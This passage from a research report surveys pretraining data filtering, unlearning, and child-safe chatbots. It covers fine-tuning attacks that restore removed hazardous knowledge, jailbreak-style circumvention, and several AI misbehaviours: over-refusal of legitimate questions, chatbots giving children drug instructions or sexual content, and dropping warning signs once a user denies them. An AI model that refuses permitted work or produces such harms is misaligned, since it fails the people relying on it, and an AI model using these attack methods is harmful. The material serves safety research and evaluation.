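| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
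| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder version, filtering lowered the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing and barely affected their general ability. The apparent improvement to 57.9% came almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it probably means little.

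O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subject by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about it, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted this attack, which used more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, a method applied after pretraining, but did not change the filtered models' scores. This resistance is especially useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, because its customers could undo unlearning by accident.

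But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That seems like a real obstacle, at least for a novice.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data to make the models even harder to retrain. This didn't clearly help, and it raised the models' scores on several tests, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with the vocabulary.

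### A filtered model can still read

Like unlearning, filtering doesn't stop a model from understanding a text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A company that filters its corpus should therefore also restrict what the model's search tool returns.

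The same weakness could be useful in a closed product. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. A vaccine researcher would get answers based on the database, while members of the public would use the filtered model without it.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. Their classifier used two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because a word such as "virus" can be about medicine or computing depending on what comes before and after it.

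The researchers tried two ways of dealing with the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads them as context but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

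For the largest model, filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens caused a slowdown of over 7,000 times. This means the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed. Some of their answers to health questions were very strange. A model trained with loss masking answered that bullying and social media can contribute to botulism, and one trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat.

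A model that gives confident nonsense about botulism isn't safe for a clinic or a school, so it also needs to learn to refuse such questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without a noticeable rise in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes learning to refuse easier because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

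When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can partly compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

### Knowledge in removable weights

A developer may want both a full model and a restricted one, and pretraining each separately is expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a way to get both from a single training run. They reserve a small part of the network for the sensitive subject and train it as follows:

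- Text labelled as sensitive changes only the reserved weights.
- The model processes some clearly harmless text with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to get the restricted version, and keeps an intact copy for approved users.

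When the classifier misses some sensitive text, this method works better than filtering. Once the reserved weights have specialised in the subject, even unlabelled text about it mostly changes those weights. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The percentage was lower for larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

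They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. An attacker then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring its loss on the subject back to that of an ordinary model. The attacker needed 85 million tokens when all biology articles were filtered out of the corpus, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and environmental science were filtered out too. After RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations, the attacker needed only 13 million. The removable weights reduced computing efficiency by about 5% but kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did.

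For a company in Anthropic's position, this is probably the most attractive of these ideas. Someone who stole the restricted version's weights wouldn't get the removed knowledge, whereas someone who stole Fable's would get everything in Mythos. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, and those models were too small for a useful test of dangerous abilities. The two versions would also share nearly all their other weights, so they would share most of their other faults.

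Rathi and Radford suggest making the pair differently, by training the filtered model for the public and then teaching the missing material to a copy for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

### Training against the discarded text

A filter normally throws away the text it removes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi use some of that text to train the model to be worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents. This adds only about 2% to the computation.

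They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a research database, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. Its last column compares each model's loss on general text before the attack with the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Change in general loss |
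|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

The RMU figure is for both methods together, since Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model.

Suppression during pretraining multiplied the attacker's work by 20. The timing seems crucial, because gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining made almost no difference in a model half the size. This may be because the ordinary training between suppression steps keeps repairing the model's general abilities, so the damage builds up mainly in medicine.

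Still, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, and the attack took about 50 steps. The advantage also depended on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than the one trained with token filtering.

### Why the figures disagree

Filtering looks very strong in *Deep Ignorance* and very weak in *DETER*, with the Wikipedia experiment in between.

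| Study | Parameters | Subject removed | What the attacker tried to restore | Medical or biology tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Correct answers to questions | Resisted 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | All biology | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85–92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Loss on PubMed papers | 0.10 million |

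The most important difference is what counts as a successful attack. In a model with 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. Before the attack, the filtered model's loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. After 0.12 million tokens, or only about three steps of about 41,000 tokens each, the filtered model predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but its loss on the answers was 1.54 higher, a slightly larger gap than before. The attack had apparently taught it the style of medical papers but very little medicine.

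The gap the attacker had to close was also small. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered model had little practice with the style of PubMed. At 1 billion parameters, filtering had raised the loss on PubMed by only 0.21. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on roughly 137 million tokens of biology articles and the test used more articles of the same kind, so the attacker had to replace most of that training.

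The studies also differ in subject and filter. Medicine appears all over the web, so some of it gets past almost any filter. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of the corpus, and their filter caught 99% of the medical documents, but fragments of medical text remained in other documents. The biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed is much more specialised, and the remaining text probably taught their models little about it.

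Finally, the attacks weren't equally strong. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that restored the loss fastest. For the filtered 1-billion-parameter model, that rate was 50 times the one O'Brien and colleagues used. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a suitable rate depends on the model and the training method, but a more aggressive attack on the larger model might have been more successful.

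*Deep Ignorance* is the better evidence on whether retraining brings back facts, because it tested for facts. The *DETER* results are a good reason not to judge a restricted model by a single loss figure. Despite their differences, the studies all found that filtering withstands retraining longer than unlearning does. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal.

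### From small models to flagships

A current flagship may be hundreds of times larger than most of these models, and the trends with size are mixed. The slowdown from filtering grew with model size, and so did the benefit of suppression. But in *DETER*, document filtering by itself was slightly easier to undo in larger models, taking 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model and 0.10 million for the largest.

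Even a very large slowdown leaves a flagship with some knowledge. The invented flagship with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain. If token removal still gave a slowdown of 7,000 at that size, the flagship would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly twice the computing used for the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained. With document filtering and a slowdown of 30, it would match an unfiltered model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations, over six times the computing used for each model in *Deep Ignorance*. If the slowdown kept growing with model size, the flagship would know less.

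A filter also misses more hazardous text in a larger corpus. Suppose 0.1% of the text is hazardous and the filter catches 98% of it. After filtering, a corpus of 550 billion tokens would still contain 11 million hazardous tokens, and one of 10 trillion would contain 200 million. Large models tend to learn more from each example, so a flagship could learn quite a lot from what remains. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering could become less effective beyond some size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that passed the filter.

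*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters for low-quality text, not dangerous text, and finds that large models with enough training benefit even from data that such filters would normally reject. If this also applies to safety filters, removing 8% or 20% of a corpus to catch a small amount of hazardous material could hurt a flagship's performance more than a small model's.

Filtering would probably leave a flagship with less knowledge of a subject than an unfiltered model of the same size. A developer would have to test the finished model to learn how much less.

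### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies already do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results.

More recent disclosures can be just as brief. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data before pretraining. It leaves filtering tailored to individual harms for future models and doesn't give error rates for the filters. With so little information, a customer can't tell whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject or has only learned to refuse questions about it.

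### Facts and skills

Filtering works best on facts that appear in few documents and that a model can't infer from other material. For example, the result of an experiment on a virus may appear in only a handful of papers. If the filter removes those papers, the model can't learn the result from the rest of its training data.

Programming is different because attacking a computer system requires reading code, noticing mistakes and testing ideas, and a model learns all of these from ordinary software and discussions of bugs. A developer can remove guides to writing exploits, but can't remove the underlying skill without ruining the model's ability to program. Claude Opus 5, for example, became good at finding vulnerabilities without cyber-focused training.

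Even medicine and biology are hard to separate completely. In the 1-billion-parameter model from *DETER*, filtering with suppression raised the loss on medical answers by 4.09, on biology answers by 0.59 and on answers in other subjects by only 0.16. Attacking and defending software overlap far more than medicine and general biology do, so filtering out material on attacks would probably do much more damage to a model's defensive skills.

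Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about a subject, which isn't necessarily the text that makes a model good at it. A chemistry textbook or a collection of logic puzzles might help a model with a dangerous task without mentioning it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar problem with image generators, which still produced some unsafe pictures when their training data contained none that the filter had labelled unsafe.

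## Would a chatbot trained for children from the start be safer?

In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated Google's under-13 and teen versions of Gemini as high risk. Its announcement, *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), says both appear to be the adult version with extra safety features, and argues that companies should design chatbots for children from the start. Companies could fix much of what the testers criticised through better product design, without training a new model. No company appears to have released a capable chatbot pretrained for children, so nobody has directly tested whether one would be safer. Research on small models suggests that selecting gentler training text isn't enough, and that a model behaves better if the text covers harmful subjects and explains them.

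### What testers found in Gemini

Parents can let a child under 13 use Gemini through a supervised Google account. When Common Sense Media tested such accounts, the average answer had a reading level between the 10th and 11th grades, which American pupils reach at about 16. Only a quarter of the answers fell below 8th-grade level. A 5-year-old and a 12-year-old got the same answers, because Gemini didn't use the age that Google had on file.

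The filters were inconsistent. Gemini refused to explain where to get caffeine or to write a story about a monster chasing a girl, but it gave child accounts specific instructions for getting illegal drugs. It also refused to describe a fatal injury graphically, but then suggested focusing on the "sensory details" instead and wrote the description when the tester agreed.

Testers for Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* held long conversations with Gemini on 13 mental health topics. It often responded well to an obvious statement in a short chat, but it missed symptoms that came up gradually. In one conversation it said the user might be having a delusion, then dropped the subject when the tester replied that nothing was wrong.

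According to Shrivastava (2025), in *Google's Gemini AI reportedly unsafe for teens despite guardrails*, Google questioned the testing methods and said that some items in the report weren't available to under-18 accounts. It also acknowledged that some answers hadn't worked as intended, and added protections. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes checks that compare a request with the company's policies, including those for teenagers, and trigger either a block or a safer response. That fits the testers' impression of an adult model with extra filters, though Google may also have fine-tuned the model for young users.

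The school version got the same rating in January 2026. Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026) describes it as the consumer product with added features for complying with school privacy laws. Administrators can mark pupils as under 18, but they can't turn off conversations about mental health. In one test, Gemini responded appropriately to a statement about self-harm and then listed poisonous household chemicals in its next answer. The school version could end a conversation it classified as unsafe, which the testers found helpful. But it stopped expressing concern about psychosis when the tester typed "there's nothing wrong with me", almost exactly as the teen version had.

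This looks like a flaw that passed from one Gemini product to another, but the testers note that other chatbots also miss symptoms scattered through a conversation. A company that pretrained a new model could have the same problem, because most chatbots learn to be agreeable during fine-tuning.

### Two meanings of "built for children"

A company can build a product for children by giving it simple screens, short answers, pictures, and settings that teachers control. It could also pretrain a model on text selected for children. Common Sense Media's tests strongly support designing the product for children. They didn't compare Gemini with a model pretrained for children, so they can't show that Gemini's pretraining was the problem.

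Some of the failures probably happened simply because the model wasn't told that the user was a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models on children's questions. When nothing suggested that the user was a child, the models' average scores were between 2.74 and 3.31 out of 5. When the system prompt said that the child was aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8. Google had the ages of its young users but didn't pass them on to Gemini, partly to protect their privacy. Passing on an age band would have been much easier than training a new model.

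Ratings of other chatbots also suggest that starting from an adult model doesn't by itself determine how safe a chatbot is. According to Shrivastava, Common Sense Media had earlier rated ChatGPT a moderate risk and Claude, which is for adults, a minimal risk. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that the organisation receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media says funders have no role in testing or scoring.

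### What companies have built

OpenAI has concentrated on identifying young users and changing how ChatGPT treats them. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the user is probably under 18, or the system isn't confident, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous challenges, romantic role play and several other kinds of content. Adults wrongly given these limits can restore full access by taking a selfie for an identity-checking service.

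In August 2026 OpenAI turned these protections into a named product, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The product is for users aged 13 to 17 and adds reminders to take breaks, warnings before they upload sensitive images, and a prompt to use study mode when they seem to be avoiding their homework. Parents can set hours when study mode is on by default, which they couldn't do when study mode launched. ChatGPT is also not supposed to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI refers to protections in both the model and the product, but it doesn't claim to have pretrained a separate model.

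A product for minors works only if the company can identify which users are minors. If age prediction identifies 90% of teenagers, the other 10% get the adult version, no matter how well the company trained the teenage one. Children also use AI outside chatbots. In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) rated the AI answers in Google Search an unacceptable risk to children and complained that users can't turn them off. Google told Axios that it couldn't reproduce the findings and that parents can turn off search entirely.

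Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. The company described stricter limits on romantic and other sensitive content but didn't mention different pretraining data. In November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s. It said people had raised questions about how such chat affects teenagers even when the content controls work perfectly. Better training text wouldn't resolve that concern, because a lonely teenager could become dependent on a chatbot that never says anything inappropriate.

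Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, made the most explicit promise of a children's chatbot on 20 July 2025, when he announced "Baby Grok", "an app dedicated to kid-friendly content", in a post reproduced in The Daily Beast's *Prolific Procreator Elon Musk Announces AI App for Kids* (2025). He gave no further details, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Musk Says xAI Will Make Kid-Friendly App Called Baby Grok*. As of late 2026, xAI doesn't appear to have released a separate app with that name or explained how it would train one. A parents' guide from Protect Young Eyes mentions that xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a Kids Mode "sometimes marketed as" Baby Grok, but this is weak evidence that the two are the same project.

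Kids Mode is a setting inside the main Grok app. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) rated Grok an unacceptable risk. Users who say they are under 18 get the default chat, a story mode, a trivia game and a red panda companion called Good Rudi. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations, Good Rudi began to speak in the voices of the adult companions and produce explicit sexual content. Grok also described sexual assault as "regret sex" to a tester using a 14-year-old's account in Kids Mode. The website didn't ask users' ages.

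The change of voice suggests that Good Rudi shares software with the adult companions and that xAI hadn't separated them properly. A separate app would have helped here, because it couldn't have switched to voices it didn't contain. But xAI could have built that app around its existing language model.

### Models trained on children's text

Adults write most of the text on the web, mostly for other adults. For *KidLM*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) looked for more suitable text in 21 sources, such as children's news sites. They gathered about 286,000 documents, or 68 million tokens, written for children and sometimes by them. Website editors had already reviewed the material.

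That is far too little text to pretrain a chatbot. Nayeem and Rafiei instead derived KidLM from an existing model, RoBERTa, by continuing its training. RoBERTa has 125 million parameters and fills in missing words, but it can't hold a conversation.

The extra training changed the model's predictions. For the missing word in "I am scared of ...", RoBERTa's top prediction was "death" and KidLM's was "spiders". On text for second-grade pupils, KidLM's perplexity was 21.4, compared with 32.2 for RoBERTa. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. KidLM also gave less toxic answers to questions such as why a certain social group is "so ...". It averaged 65.3 on a scale where 100 is the least toxic, compared with 53.8 for RoBERTa.

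The researchers changed the training method for a second version, KidLM+. They hid 15% of very common words such as "he", 20% of other easy words and 25% of the remaining words, so that the model got more practice at predicting the informative ones. Its answers about social groups were much more positive than KidLM's, but it could also be cheerful when that was inappropriate. When the researchers removed "bloodshed" from a sentence about observers who hadn't stopped it, KidLM+ suggested "villagers", "goats" and "fun".

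Nayeem and Rafiei present such answers as simpler and free of stereotypes, but the answers also lose the meaning of the sentence. A pupil who asks about a war needs an accurate answer in easy words. The study didn't test how the model handled sexual content, violent crime or hate speech, so the model's better scores cover only a small part of child safety.

Other researchers have pretrained small models from scratch on the kind of language children hear. The model in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) learned from about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) used 50 million words of speech to children, adult conversation, children's stories, and film and television subtitles. Researchers built these models to study how language learning works, so they wanted realistic text, and what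 children hear includes a lot that nobody would choose for a children's product.

Training only on speech addressed to children doesn't produce a generally better model either. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) concludes from earlier work that such training helps mainly on very specific tests or with special training schedules. In one such test, which checks grammar using a limited vocabulary, a model with 5 million parameters matched one with 125 million. But good grammar won't help a chatbot recognise that an adult is threatening the child it's talking to.

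### Explaining harmful subjects instead of deleting them

A developer with more data could pretrain on the safest part of the general web. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safety Pretraining* with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They created SafeLM, which Shang and colleagues later used as a safer teacher for distillation. *Safety Pretraining* used classifiers to give each web document a harm score from 0 to 5. One pretraining run used only documents that scored 0.

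They also tried adding new kinds of text:

- A language model rewrote moderately harmful documents, with scores of 1 to 3, to explain the harm. For example, it turned a web page about postcards of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about that history.
- The worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
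- The model then turned those refusals into articles about the ethics of the behaviour, which the researchers called moral education.

After pretraining, every model received the same kind of chat and safety training, and then refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because harmless training of this kind can weaken refusals, and measured how many harmful requests the models complied with.

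| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that worked |
|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Pretraining only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A difference of five percentage points in one small model is weak evidence for this, and the safest text was also less varied. The steady improvement as the researchers added explanations and refusals is stronger evidence.

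The researchers cut the rate to about 8% by also putting a warning marker at random points in unsafe pretraining text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30% after the maths training.

These results are consistent with the evidence that filtering can keep dangerous facts out of a model. But a children's chatbot mostly needs to avoid cruelty, recognise danger and explain difficult subjects gently, which it can learn from examples. However, the tests used harmful requests like those an adult attacker might make, so the benefit for ordinary conversations with children is still a guess.

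### Could toxic text make a model easier to control?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and put unedited abuse into the corpus. Researchers can make a model less toxic by steering its activations away from the direction that represents toxicity, but that direction may overlap with those of other features. The researchers defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

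Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from slang. The model then becomes more polite but worse at understanding teenagers' slang.

Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. The researchers first trained a tiny network that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions, where at most four directions can be at right angles. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features overlapped unusually heavily with others. Adding more examples of them sharply reduced the overlap. By the same logic, a model that sees very little toxic text may not represent toxicity distinctly, which makes it harder to remove toxicity without affecting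 anything else.

To test this in language models, Li and colleagues pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying toxic statements, but they also wrote more toxic text.

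The researchers then shifted the activations of 30 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, away from toxicity. After this, models trained with some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained with none, but toxicity rose again when there was too much 4chan text. Li and colleagues don't recommend using as much as 25%, which they included to be sure of finding the best amount.

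A company making a children's product should be cautious about this result. The treatment has to work every time the model writes an answer, and if it fails, a child gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also leave the treatment out. The rewritten documents used by Maini and colleagues seem a better way to teach a model about abuse, because the model can learn what abuse is without being trained to write it. But the two studies used different models and tests, so they can't show which approach works better.

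### Would a small children's model be good enough?

The main obstacle to training a separate model is that it might not be capable enough to look after a child in difficulty. If pretraining the invented flagship cost $100 million, the computing to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of selected text would cost about $90,000 at the same rate, which many companies could afford.

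Children rarely describe their problems in clinical terms, so a chatbot has to notice hints. When Arif and colleagues reworded questions to suggest that a child was asking, large models such as Gemma-4-31B adapted well, but the smaller Llama models improved only modestly. In five-question conversations, answer quality fell fastest for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and for Llama-3.3-70B, so size isn't the only factor. Gemini, from a leading company, has also missed warning signs.

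The answers got worse mainly because the models refused more often without helping and gave less emotional support. Their content didn't generally become more harmful. A small model trained on gentle text could fail in the same way, by politely turning away a frightened child, and a filter for bad language wouldn't detect the failure.

There is also not enough children's text. The 300 billion tokens in the example are about 4,400 times as many as Nayeem and Rafiei collected. They point out that a developer could add more sources and repeat the best material during training, but this would hardly close the gap. The obvious solution is to have a flagship write the rest. The children's model would then learn the flagship's standard for a suitable answer, including its mistakes. It might also pick up hidden traits through subliminal learning.

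Maini and colleagues faced the same problem. They used an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B, to generate their 100 billion tokens of safer web text. A new model trained on that much generated text is partly derived from the existing one, which weakens the case for starting from scratch.

Fine-tuning an existing model on good answers for children is much easier than training one from scratch, and the early results are encouraging. Arif and colleagues made KIDLlama from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Six larger models generated answers to children's questions, and the answers went through two rounds of revision based on critiques from a judge model. The team trained KIDLlama on about 22,000 answers that got full marks, then trained it further using rewards from a smaller judge model.

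Three people compared KIDLlama's answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, and were asked only which was better for a child. They preferred KIDLlama in 60% of their 270 judgments and Qwen in 36%. A child psychologist who made a separate blind comparison also preferred KIDLlama, though the expert reviewers thought it sometimes validated the child's feelings too much. In a set of 16 answers about turning to a trusted adult, KIDLlama always named a safe person, such as a teacher or school nurse, while the original Llama never did.

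Some jailbreaks that work on Llama would probably also work on KIDLlama. That matters more for a 15-year-old who enjoys trying to jailbreak chatbots than for an eight-year-old with a question about a friend. To reduce the problem, a developer could include explained and rewritten text when it pretrains its next flagship, then fine-tune that model for children. The children's version would keep the flagship's ability to follow a complicated conversation, and every other version would also benefit from the safer pretraining.

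## Can a restricted version rely on the original model's safety tests?

A company can reuse the original model's safety tests for a restricted version if the weights are the same and the tests measured the model's own tendencies. If it changes the weights, adds filters or gives the model to children, it needs new tests of whatever the change could affect. European rules let companies skip some repeat testing and place few duties on a company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

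### The same weights in another product

Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an automated assessment of Mythos 5's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8, showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model. It inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model".

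Mythos 5's safety tests are good evidence of how Fable 5 handles requests that the filters let through. Fable 5 answers these requests with the same weights, so it should deceive users about as often as Mythos 5 does. The two versions' nearly identical results on harmful requests support this.

A restricted version can rely on the original model's tests of dangerous abilities only when they show that the original lacks the ability. If Mythos 5 can't design a virus, Fable 5 can't either. But if Mythos 5 can, Anthropic still has to test how reliably the filters stop Fable 5 from doing it.

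Fable 5 also isn't just Mythos 5 with some answers missing, because in Anthropic's apps Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. The overall share of bad answers is

(1 − f) × m + f × o

where f is the share of requests that the filters flag, m is how often Mythos 5's weights give a bad answer to the other requests, and o is how often Opus 4.8 gives one to the flagged requests. If f is 5%, m is 1% and o is 3%, the total is 1.1%, which is close to the figure for Mythos 5's weights alone. But for a biologist in June, f was close to 100%, so the quality of the answers depended almost entirely on Opus 4.8.

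### Which model answered?

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had trouble telling which of the two models had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. Testers who connected their own software got refusals instead, and had to either count these as failures or retry the questions on Opus 4.8.

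The way a tester handled refusals could greatly change a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8's help, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points.

The rate of switching also varied a lot. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals for nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's own figure was under 5% of sessions. These figures are compatible, since they count different things and the benchmarks probably contain more science than ordinary use does. But they show that an average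 over all customers can be far from the rate for a particular group.

ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rule would have exposed its private questions. It said it would publish results if it could run the tests without exposing them.

Testing with the filters off wouldn't solve the problem, because the public can't use that version. With the filters on, results can go out of date whenever the company adjusts a filter, as Anthropic did with its biology filter in August. Testers should therefore record the date and which model gave each answer.

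### When the weights or the users change

A derived model's weights differ from the original's, so its behaviour can differ too. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. They told both models to help 12-year-olds with maths and not to answer anything irrelevant, then sent them 299 questions they considered unsafe for children. Llama refused 92.6% of the questions and DeepSeek's version refused 22.4%.

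The rates were 8.4% and 6.4% when the system prompt said only that the chatbot was a teaching assistant for children. A company that compared the two models using only this prompt would have concluded they were equally safe. The distillation seems to have damaged the model's ability to follow restrictions, which shows up only when the prompt contains one.

A new audience can also make old tests inadequate, even if the weights stay the same. Advice to talk to family would pass most safety tests written for adults, but it could be unsafe for a child being harmed by a relative. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to children's questions in which a parent or other relative might have been causing the harm. In 24.6% of the answers, the model recommended going to a parent or family member without specifying someone uninvolved. Only 30.8% explicitly recommended an adult who wasn't implicated.

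### What Europe lets companies skip

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, contains a formal version of Anthropic's inference. The code is voluntary, and *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

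Under the chapter, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can compare a model with a "safe reference model". The reference must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
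- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The other model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that risk.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
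- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.

A company that can justify this status in its report to the AI Office may skip independent external evaluation for that risk. It also doesn't need to publish a summary of the report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

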